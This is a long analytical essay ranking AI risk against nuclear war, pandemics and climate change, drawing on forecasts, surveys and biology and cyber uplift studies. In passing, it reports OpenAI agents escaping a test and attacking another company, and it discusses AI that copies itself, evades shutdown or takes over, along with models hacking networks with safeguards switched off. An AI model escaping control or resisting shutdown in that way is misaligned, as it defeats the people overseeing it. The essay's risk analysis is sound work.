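|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 50 years | 2.24 | 2.19 | 0.49 |
| Years 1 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Years 6 to 10 | 2.50 | 1.99 | 0.50 |

Starting the slow programme a year late reduces its benefit by only 0.05 points if the risk is spread evenly over time, but by ten times as much if the risk falls in years six to ten. A risk concentrated in particular years can therefore need work now even if it is no larger in total than one that could wait. But if the danger is only a few years away, the slow programme finishes too late and only the weaker measure helps.

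Nobody knows which row applies to AI. Suppose a planner is sure that the risk will arrive within ten years but doesn't know in which half. The slow programme has the higher expected benefit unless the chance of the earlier period exceeds about 83 percent, because it reduces the risk so much more if it finishes in time. On these assumptions, the case for patience is stronger than many people with short timelines would expect. But the calculation also assumes that a slow programme could halve the risk, and nobody has shown that one could.

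### Which slow work still pays

In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord applies similar reasoning to his own work. He gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, roughly meaning AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that has doubled the pace of science and technology. His 80 percent interval runs from 3 years to 100. He estimates that a new book would take about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. Since he sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive before then, the book keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. If that chance were 60 percent, it would keep only 40 percent. Ord published these estimates before several other forecasts moved to earlier dates because of METR's findings at Anthropic.

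Ord also warns officials against treating uncertainty as a reason to wait. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year should not carry on as if it won't. With AI, he expects the uncertainty to last until the events arrive, when only blunt emergency responses will be left.

Small changes in assumptions can reverse a decision about whether to start work now or study first. In *Timelines to what?*, tlevin (2026) considers spending 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy that would make the student's work 40 percent more useful from 2029 through 2036. On estimates from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, 15 percent of the importance of decisions about AI falls before 2029 and 45 percent between 2029 and 2036. The student would give up 15 percentage points and gain 18 (40 percent of 45), so the degree is worth it. tlevin then triples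 the weight of the years before 2029, because fewer people would be working on the problem if AI came that soon, and because it is clearer which companies and techniques would matter. The student would now give up 45 points and still gain only 18. The multiplier of three is a rough adaptation of survey answers to a different question, but any multiplier above 1.2 would make the degree the worse choice.

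The answer also depends on how soon a person can have influence. In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd argued that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline. A senior official can act this year, but a new graduate may have little influence until later.

Short AI timelines also reduce the value of slow work on other risks. Suppose the even risk in the table is a pandemic, and AI changes the world so much after ten years that the programme no longer matters. The programme then protects people for only five years, and its benefit falls from 2.24 points to about 0.25. Someone who expected this would prefer early warning of outbreaks to a long effort to refit buildings with germicidal lamps, and would prefer adapting to climate change to cutting emissions. If AI instead spreads as slowly as electricity did, the programme keeps its full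 benefit of 2.24 points. Neglecting emissions because of a mistaken AI forecast would also do lasting harm, because the carbon dioxide would stay in the air.

### Money that grows while it waits

Donors, unlike researchers, can wait by investing their money. If $1,000 earns 5 percent a year, it becomes about $17 million in 200 years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good*. Philip Trammell, an economics researcher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, is the best-known advocate of patient philanthropy. His *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (2018) compares the return on an investment with the rate at which doing good becomes more expensive. He thinks learning matters more than either, because donors today cannot forecast the long-run effects of their gifts well.

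Waiting may look even better when other donors are impatient. Trammell's *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021) models funders who support the same cause but differ in patience. In various circumstances, the patient funders invest all their money for long periods and leave the others to pay for current work.

This assumes that the money can still do good when the donor spends it. A 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years is about 4.4 percent a year. If a donor's money became useless once transformative AI arrived, this risk would cancel nearly all of a 5 percent return. With the forecasts of 2027, waiting would be a clear loss. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* modelled the choice for funders of AI safety and concluded that they should probably spend more now. Money that donors hold back can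 also be lost in more ordinary ways. The FTX Foundation, one of the funders the paper discussed, disappeared when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson dispute the idea that money stops being useful once powerful AI arrives. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, they suggest that donors who invest with AI in mind could plausibly see returns of 10 to 100 times. They recommend that philanthropists spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, when it might pay for AI workers, which would be much easier to hire in large numbers than people.

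*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested large donors might give away about 5 percent of their budgets before the end of 2029. Carol N argues for 30 to 50 percent, partly because many future donors already hold investments in AI and would grow richer at the same time as a donor who waited. Manifund's version adds that donors should spend while people still have some power, and that paying AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over.

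Even the 5 percent figure allows for some work today. Researchers also face a different choice from donors, because they can't save a year of labour for later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accordingly recommends that experienced researchers who can start immediately focus on the possibility that AI research becomes fully automated by about 2027, and that funders focus on dates closer to 2035.

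### Is this an unusually influential time?

The case for investing is stronger if later generations will have better opportunities than people have now. MacAskill once argued that they probably will, in a paper that Riley Harris explains in *Summary: Are we living at the hinge of history?* If people settled just 0.1 percent of the stars in the Milky Way, with an Earth-sized population at each, a trillion trillion people would be yet to live. Before we look at any evidence, the chance that someone alive today is among the million most influential people would then be one in a million trillion. MacAskill also argued that influence has grown with knowledge. A rich, educated European in 1600 knew nothing of most existential risks and could have done little about them, and people in 2400 may be similarly far ahead of people now.

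Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that the first argument assumes humanity will survive. People who call this a critical time usually mean that it might not. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the current generation of 7.7 billion is the last. If it is, there are no later generations to count, so a million people would be 1 in 7,700 of the total. Multiplying by 10 percent gives odds of at least 1 in 77,000. That is still a low starting probability, but about ten trillion times higher than MacAskill's. A sceptic could fairly reply that the 10 percent figure is the point in dispute.

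Mogensen finds the second argument unclear about what counts as influence. MacAskill measures the good people can do by spending directly and leaves out what they achieve by investing. Much of what earlier generations did for later ones, such as passing on knowledge and values, could count as investment, so leaving investment out makes the past look less influential than it was.

Working on AI safety now makes sense if some of the work would do more good now than later, even if this is not the most influential time in history. People in 2300 may be wiser and richer, but they cannot prevent a catastrophe in 2030. MacAskill's argument matters most to a donor choosing between AI safety and a fund meant to last for centuries.

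MacAskill has since changed his mind about much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that forecasts based on the mechanism behind a particular change had done better on COVID-19, solar power and AI than forecasts that expected broad historical trends to continue. He also pointed out that investment in AI can grow from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once, which makes rapid progress more likely in this decade than in most others. He acknowledged that he had kept no formal score of the forecasts, and that superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, did not share many of his views.

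### What is left of the Mars comparison

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. This was a reasonable objection at the time, and close to Ord's point about nearsightedness. Large language models and the transformer, the design they rely on, did not exist yet. A safety method built around the systems of 2015 might have been useless for later ones.

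Abstract work from that period still proved useful. MacAskill attended seminars in 2012 and 2013 for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and found them frustratingly remote from reality. He now says he was wrong, because their ideas became enormously influential in the discussion of AI risk. That influence fits Ord's view that early work helps mainly by setting a direction and bringing in other people, though it is not a working safeguard.

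Researchers no longer have to guess what the systems will look like, because they can study models that have broken out of a test and attacked another company, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Researchers also need to test a current model soon, because its developer may replace it within months and will want the results before training the next one.

Nearsightedness remains a good objection to detailed work on systems several generations away. Forethought suggests that today's models might be unusually safe because they learn from human writing and pick up a deep understanding of human values. A future system trained from scratch to win strategy games might lack that understanding, and methods that control today's models could fail on it. Such a change is more likely the longer powerful AI takes to arrive, so the case for waiting is strongest for people with long timelines who want to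 do highly specific research.

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* gives people who may not finish their research a reason to begin anyway. AIs capable of research could later take over their unfinished plans, and people would then rely less on the AI's judgement about what to study. This would help only if people could tell whether the AI had done the research honestly and well, which they can start learning to do with today's models.

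## How large is the risk beside nuclear war, pandemics and climate change?

A donor who accepts that some AI safety work should start now still has to weigh it against work on nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, which requires a common scale. Several groups have built such scales since 2020, and where AI ranks depends heavily on what each group chose to measure.

### Seventeen threats to health

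In the most recent comparison, published in October 2026, the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health listed 17 threats that could do great damage between 2025 and 2100 and that governments could still reduce. The list includes smoking, air pollution and poor schooling as well as wars and pandemics. Dockrill's *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (2026) reports that the commission sees "extinction potential" in only two of the 17, malicious AI and nuclear conflict, and considers the probability low for both. The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely to strike this century. It also left out mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, because nobody has created any yet.

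The commission measured harm in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death, and COVID-19 cost roughly 500 million of them. For each threat, the commission modelled a plausible best future and a plausible worst one. The difference between them is the burden that policy could avoid, as World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains. Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) gives the figures for six of the threats:

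| Threat | Avoidable DALYs, 2025–2100 |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion |

Obesity ranks first among the 17 threats on this measure, with more than twice the burden of AI. But only AI and nuclear war could end humanity by 2100. The rankings differ because obesity already harms people in every country and will continue to, while much of the AI figure reflects a small chance of an enormous loss.

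*Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) traces that small chance to a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters put the odds of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.4 percent and AI specialists put them at 3 percent. The commission's nuclear figures, 9.35 billion DALYs and 133 million deaths, work out at about 70 DALYs per death. At that rate, a 0.4 percent chance of killing 9 billion people would mean an expected loss of about 2.5 billion DALYs, well below nuclear conflict. A 3 percent chance would mean about 19 billion, which would put AI above education and inequality. The commission's figure for AI, 10.4 billion, lies between the two. This rough calculation does not reconstruct the commission's method, which may also count AI disasters short of extinction, but it shows that the choice of forecast could move AI a long way up or down the table without any new evidence about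 the risk.

The rows are also harder to compare than their common unit suggests. The commission adjusted the AI and nuclear figures for how likely those disasters are, while the climate figure compares warming of about 1.8°C with warming of 4.4°C, and many climate scientists now think the hotter scenario is unlikely. But the climate figure covers only direct harms such as extreme heat and air pollution, not drought or displacement, and it stops in 2100, when the damage from today's emissions would still be growing.

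The commission uses "malicious AI" chiefly to mean misuse, such as using AI to design pathogens, bring down governments or wreck financial systems. Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn*, quotes a passage that adds loss of control as a "final pathway". But the tournament asked about extinction caused by AI through any route, so the 10.4 billion figure doesn't isolate either misuse or loss of control. The commission also counts AI-designed pathogens under AI and lists only "naturally occurring" pandemics separately, so a comparison of the two categories counts some of the most dangerous pandemics as AI risks.

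### A survey of 272 specialists

A second large study from 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, looked only at AI. It asked 272 specialists to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. The researchers, from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates, see the group's answers, and then answer again. According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the participants came from 37 countries and included corporate risk managers, professors and staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes.

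The specialists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if developers and governments carried on as usual. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the results as a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions. The study defined a catastrophe much more broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. A specialist could therefore give a high probability while expecting AI to cause a very expensive accident that killed few people.

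The 18 estimates also overlap, because many specialists probably had the same few disasters in mind under several headings. An AI agent that escaped its developer's control and attacked a bank could count as a security failure, a dangerous capability and a misaligned goal. If the estimates described independent events, each with a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 85 percent, but the overlap probably makes that figure too high.

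Saeri and colleagues did not ask about nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, so their results cannot rank AI against them. Climate change would score close to 100 percent on the financial part of the definition, because the damage from a single storm can pass the threshold. The survey is more useful for showing which AI risks worry specialists most, though people who choose to work on AI risk probably expect more harm from AI than other informed people do.

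### Ord's odds for the next century

Most arguments that put AI first draw on estimates from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which gave the chance that each of the main risks would cause an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord discussed whether the risks had risen or fallen.

| Risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years (2020) | What had changed by 2024 |
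|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed: models now learned from human writing, but companies were racing each other |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed: vaccines and detection had improved, but AI might help attackers |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Worse: Russia had invaded Ukraine and a new arms race looked likely |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Better: the highest emissions paths looked less likely, and so did extreme warming from a given amount of carbon |

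He put natural pandemics at about 1 in 10,000, and asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars together at about the same.

Ord used "unaligned AI" to mean AI whose goals conflict with people's. That includes loss of control but excludes most misuse, so Ord and the Lancet Commission are mostly describing different dangers when they both rank AI near the top.

Ord based his 1 in 10 estimate partly on expert opinion. He took AI researchers to give about an even chance that AI would outperform people at almost every task within the century. An overall risk of 1 in 10 then implies about a 1 in 5 chance of disaster if such AI arrives. Many forecasters would now replace the even chance with near certainty, which would raise the overall risk to nearly 1 in 5 if nothing else changed. But the chance of disaster if such AI arrives is harder to defend than the chance that it arrives. No survey or experiment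 produced that estimate, and researchers have learned a good deal since 2020, both reassuring and alarming, about how trained models behave.

Ord warned that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If his estimate for AI were three times too high and his estimate for engineered pandemics three times too low, the two would swap places, with AI at 1 in 30 and pandemics at 1 in 10. Errors of that size would still leave nuclear war below AI, because its estimate is 100 times smaller.

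The nuclear estimate is so low because it covers only existential catastrophe. Ord thought a full-scale nuclear war could kill billions through famine, but that some people would probably survive in places such as New Zealand and later rebuild. His table therefore does not rank the dangers by how many people they might kill this century. His estimates also assume that people will go on trying to reduce each risk. The nuclear figure may be low partly because thousands of people work to keep the risk low, so it does not show that their work is unnecessary.

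### How 169 people argued about extinction

The Lancet Commission's odds come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 to try to improve on one author's judgement. The institute, co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general.

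The participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. Finally, the participants read the reasoning of another mixed team. They could revise their forecasts at each stage.

No one would be alive to reward a correct prediction of human extinction by 2100, so the organisers paid participants for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years, for accurately predicting other participants' answers to longer-term questions, and for writing persuasive arguments.

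Karger, Tetlock and colleagues published the results in 2023 as *Forecasting Existential Risks*. They defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These are the median forecasts for 2100, with each expert figure coming from the specialists in that subject:

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
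|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was about five times as likely to kill nearly everyone. Even a horrific nuclear war could leave many survivors, whereas most scenarios in which AI causes a catastrophe involve an adversary that could keep attacking. On both measures, the AI experts gave AI a higher probability than the nuclear experts gave nuclear war. But these were different groups of people, and specialists in any subject may tend to overrate its dangers. The tournament had no separate extinction question for climate change.

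Months of discussion did little to narrow the two groups' disagreement about AI. Many superforecasters thought the experts had chosen their careers because they were already worried, and had then spent years among people who agreed with them. The superforecasters also wanted strong evidence before estimating a risk far above zero, because extinction is extremely rare for a species as numerous and widespread as ours. The experts replied that the superforecasters had studied AI for only a few weeks and were extrapolating from a past without any comparable technology. No result could settle the disagreement during the tournament, and the payments gave participants only a weak incentive to change their minds.

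The institute tried again in 2023 with a smaller group, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the 22 participants spent two months reading the same material and looking for events that would change their minds. At the end, the worried half's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptical half's was 0.12 percent. One of the best questions they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude before 2030 that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Even a clear answer was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. OpenAI's agents met part of that description when they attacked Hugging Face in 2026, but people stopped them.

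The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would severely harm humanity in that time, through extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, and the worried participants gave 40 percent. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether the harm would come this century. Many sceptics expected powerful AI to arrive slowly enough for people to adapt.

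In 2025 the institute checked some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts against what had happened and found no significant difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and experts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters' median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four questions about AI performance, the superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10 percent, and the experts about 25 percent.

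That is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, to the extent that it depended on expecting slow progress. It does not show that the experts' 3 percent was right, because the check could test only how fast AI would improve, not whether improved AI would be deadly. The institute also found no clear link between a person's accuracy on the short questions and their estimate of extinction risk. Both groups gave their numbers before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a ranking that the Lancet Commission published in 2026 depends partly on what people thought of AI before then.

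### What AI researchers say

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about AI timelines and risk. The median estimate of the chance that future AI would cause human extinction, or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", was 5 percent. The mean was about 16 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. Calculating expected deaths from the mean instead of the median gives a result three times as large, although half of the researchers thought the chance was 5 percent or less.

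Small changes in wording also had large effects. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents how likely it was that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. The median rose to 10 percent, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome and so cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to picture, as often happens when people estimate rare events. The inconsistency suggests that many respondents made up a number on the spot.

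About 15 percent of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and those most interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. Still, most respondents publish at mainstream AI conferences, few work on safety, and more than two-thirds thought advanced AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones. The survey therefore makes it hard to dismiss the worry as confined to a small group of activists. But it does little to rank AI against other dangers, because Grace and colleagues did not ask about them, and researchers who are good at training models aren't necessarily good at predicting how societies will use them.

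### What a track record can rule out

Forecasts of nuclear war and pandemics can be checked against at least some history. Joi (2024), in *Halving premature deaths by 2050 is within reach, says Lancet study*, reports that an earlier Lancet commission gave a 23 percent chance of another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 within ten years and a 48 percent chance within 25. Both figures correspond to about 2.6 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one such pandemic over the 75 years to the end of the century is about 86 percent. Past outbreaks could show that the yearly figure is somewhat wrong, but they rule out one as low as 0.01 percent.

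Our survival so far also suggests that the risk of extinction from natural causes is low. Our species has lasted about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If the risk had been 1 in 1,000 per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been only about 5 percent, so the true risk is probably lower. But this argument covers only dangers that were present all along, which excludes pathogens built in a laboratory. The risk from engineered pandemics shares much of the uncertainty of the risk from AI, even though natural pandemics are among the best-understood risks on the list.

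Nuclear war falls in between. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the yearly chance had been above about 3.6 percent throughout, the chance of going 81 years without such use would have been less than 5 percent. The Lancet Commission, as quoted by Cribb, counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. If each close call had carried a 10 percent chance of war, the chance of at least one war would have been about 89 percent. At 1 percent each, it would still have been about 19 percent. This record is much less useful for estimating how many people a war would kill. Estimates of nuclear famine come from models of smoke, climate and crops that nobody has been able to test against a real nuclear war.

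The same arithmetic is almost no use for AI. People have used chatbots in large numbers for about four years without a catastrophe. Even if the chance of catastrophe were 50 percent a year, there would be about a 6 percent chance of getting through four years without one, so the record rules out only the most extreme claims. Today's chatbots are also much weaker than the systems people worry about, and ten more safe years with weak systems would be only modest evidence about a system that could outthink its developers.

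### Guesses that people use anyway

A person's informal estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is nicknamed p(doom). Geoffrey Hinton has often put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, though he said in a 2025 podcast interview that the figure was just gut feeling. Some company insiders give similar numbers for much shorter periods. Anderson reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

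Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world slowly, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash because millions of similar drivers have driven similar cars. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics and a count of asteroids. Neither method works for extinction by AI, which has no past cases and no accepted theory. Forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and writing it as "3 percent" makes it look as if it came from one of those methods.

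Looking at past cases does not solve this, because someone has to decide which cases are similar, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. A forecaster who treats AI as one more invention, like electricity or aircraft, finds that no invention has ever come close to ending humanity, and so starts with a risk estimate near zero. Another may treat AI as the arrival of a more capable rival, note that other human species disappeared after ours spread, and start much higher. The evidence about today's models is too thin to bring the two estimates together, so each depends mostly on the comparison the forecaster chose.

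A good record on other questions can't settle who is right either. Testing whether 0.4 percent or 3 percent is the better forecast would require something like 100 comparable cases. If the risk in each were 3 percent, the chance of seeing no disasters would be only 5 percent, and if it were 0.4 percent, the chance would be 67 percent. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions where events they gave a one-in-three chance happened a third of the time. Few of those questions involved probabilities as small as these, and none could have involved extinction.

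People who use these numbers accept most of this but point out that governments have to judge the size of the risk even if they don't name a number. A government with a fixed budget for preventing disasters must decide how much of it to spend on AI, and spending nothing makes sense only if the risk is tiny or nothing can be done about it. An explicit guess at least lets critics see which assumption they disagree with.

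This reply is convincing when the decision is whether to ignore the risk, but not when it is whether to fund AI safety or another cause. Ignoring the risk would be a mistake on either group's estimate, since even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent means about 30 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion, which is on the scale of COVID-19. The choice between causes depends much more on which estimate is used. In the invented budget example, AI ranked above pandemics until its probability fell from 3 percent to about 0.5 percent. The AI specialists' estimate is 3 percent and the superforecasters' is just below 0.5 percent, so the two groups would spend the next $10 million on different causes.

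Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer measures that make sense across the range of estimates. Requiring companies to report serious incidents, for example, costs little and helps whether the risk is 0.1 percent or 10 percent. Halting AI development for a decade would be very expensive, and a government could justify it only by relying on the estimates that are hardest to check.

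### Where the rankings agree

Each study's numbers could be too high or too low across the board, so the ratio between two risks is often more informative than either figure alone. Dividing the AI estimates by those for the two closest rivals gives:

| Source and measure | AI compared with nuclear war | AI compared with engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 100 times | 3 times |
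| Tournament experts, extinction | 5 times | 3 times |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 5 times | 38 times |
| Tournament experts, a tenth of humanity killed | 1.5 times | 4 times |
| Superforecasters, a tenth of humanity killed | 0.5 times | 3 times |
| Lancet Commission, avoidable DALYs | 1.1 times | No separate figure |

Every source that estimates the risk of extinction or existential catastrophe ranks AI highest, even the superforecasters, who were the most sceptical about AI. Natural disasters such as asteroids come far down every list, and neither Ord nor the Lancet Commission treats climate change as a leading cause of extinction this century. This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of sources suggests, because the commission took its extinction odds from the tournament, and many of the tournament's experts had probably read *The Precipice*.

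When the measure is mass death instead of extinction, estimates differ on whether AI or nuclear war is the larger risk. Superforecasters rate nuclear war higher, the experts rate AI slightly higher, and the Lancet Commission rates them almost equally. Estimates differ even more on nuclear war and engineered pandemics. For the worst outcomes, Ord rates engineered pandemics about 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war, the tournament's experts rate them about twice as dangerous, and the superforecasters rate them about a seventh as dangerous. Of all these events, natural pandemics are the most likely to kill millions of people in the next few decades, but they are among the least likely to end humanity.

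Most of the ratios in the table are also small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Only Ord's figure for nuclear war and the superforecasters' figure for engineered pandemics exceed the factor of about 30 that 80,000 Hours considers close to a toss-up. A donor who accepts the other ratios cannot decide where to give the next dollar based on the size of the risk alone.

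## Does AI make the other risks larger or smaller?

The long-run risks affect one another. AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and a far more capable AI might one day help stop every such attack. People who put AI first argue that AI increases the other risks, so making it safe reduces several of them at once. They also argue that safe and very capable AI would remove most of the remaining risks, so AI safety should come first.

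### Help for people who want to make a pathogen

Few people both want to start a pandemic and have the training to do it. AI could enlarge that group by teaching people who want to but don't know how.

The largest public test of this idea took place in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on tasks that stand in for making a virus. Half could use the best AI models of the time, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

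So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. People with AI tended to get further before they stalled. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

AI helps novices much more with biology on a screen than with hands-on lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on screen-based tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. One explanation is that lab work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill people pick up only by doing the work.

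Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice also mattered. They reviewed the notebooks and AI conversations from one of the trial's tasks, which began with a planning step at the computer. The trial had counted 56 people in the AI group as passing that step, but only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41 percent) succeeded at the bench, about twice the success rate the original count implied. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants. The multiplier was therefore probably modest for mid-2025 models and is probably larger for current ones, but only a new trial could measure the current multiplier.

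### Cheaper hacking and weaker codes

AI will very probably let hostile groups carry out cyberattacks faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, but it is unlikely to change what they want from those attacks, according to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability by having models attack simulated company networks. A model first broke into a small, weakly defended one in April 2026. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin,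 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, at a median cost of $168. At that price, an attacker could try a thousand networks for about $168,000.

The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Even so, models went from a first success on the easy network to repeated success on the hard one in only seven months. A safety plan that assumes a fixed level of hacking skill could be out of date before anyone carries it out.

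AI may also undermine protections that almost everyone shares. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Unlike a break-in at one organisation, a flaw in common cryptography can expose banks, hospitals and governments together. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. Newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics, do not share them, and both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027. The companies have withheld their methods, so outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the flaws are.

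Real attacks have so far been less sophisticated. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, but none that exploited a new kind of weakness. To become a global catastrophe, a cyberattack would have to do something much worse than steal data, such as shut down power and water across several countries for months or set off a war.

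### Faster decisions about nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that it could absorb a first strike and hit back. AI could weaken that confidence by searching satellite images and sonar recordings for missile launchers and submarines that are now hard to find. A government that feared losing its weapons might then prepare to fire them sooner.

AI could also leave leaders less time to think. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Software that treated the satellite data as reliable might have reported the attack as real. Better software might have detected the error sooner, so AI could make false alarms either more or less dangerous. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.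 But a president who makes the final decision may depend on AI to interpret the warning and suggest the options.

Governments keep these systems secret, so there is much less public evidence here than for biology or hacking. The possible effect is still large enough to matter. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4 percent. If AI made such a war 1.5 times as likely, that chance would rise by 2 percentage points, about as much as their whole estimate for AI. Some of them may already have included this effect in their nuclear or AI estimate.

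### Defences that work whoever attacks

A multiplier does not by itself favour work on AI. If AI makes a biological attack m times as likely, it is responsible for (m − 1)/m of the increased risk. With a multiplier of 1.4, that is 29 percent. Perfect safeguards on every AI model would leave the other 71 percent, whereas a better vaccine could help against the whole risk and against some natural outbreaks. With a multiplier of 5, AI's share rises to 80 percent, and safeguards could reduce the risk of an attack nearly as much as measures that work against every attacker.

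One set of safeguards can reduce several dangers, since a company can train the same model to refuse help with both pathogens and hacking. But safeguards protect only against people who use the safeguarded model. The NCSC attributes much of the recent rise in attacks to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Secure software would hinder those attackers too. It would also have helped in the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials.

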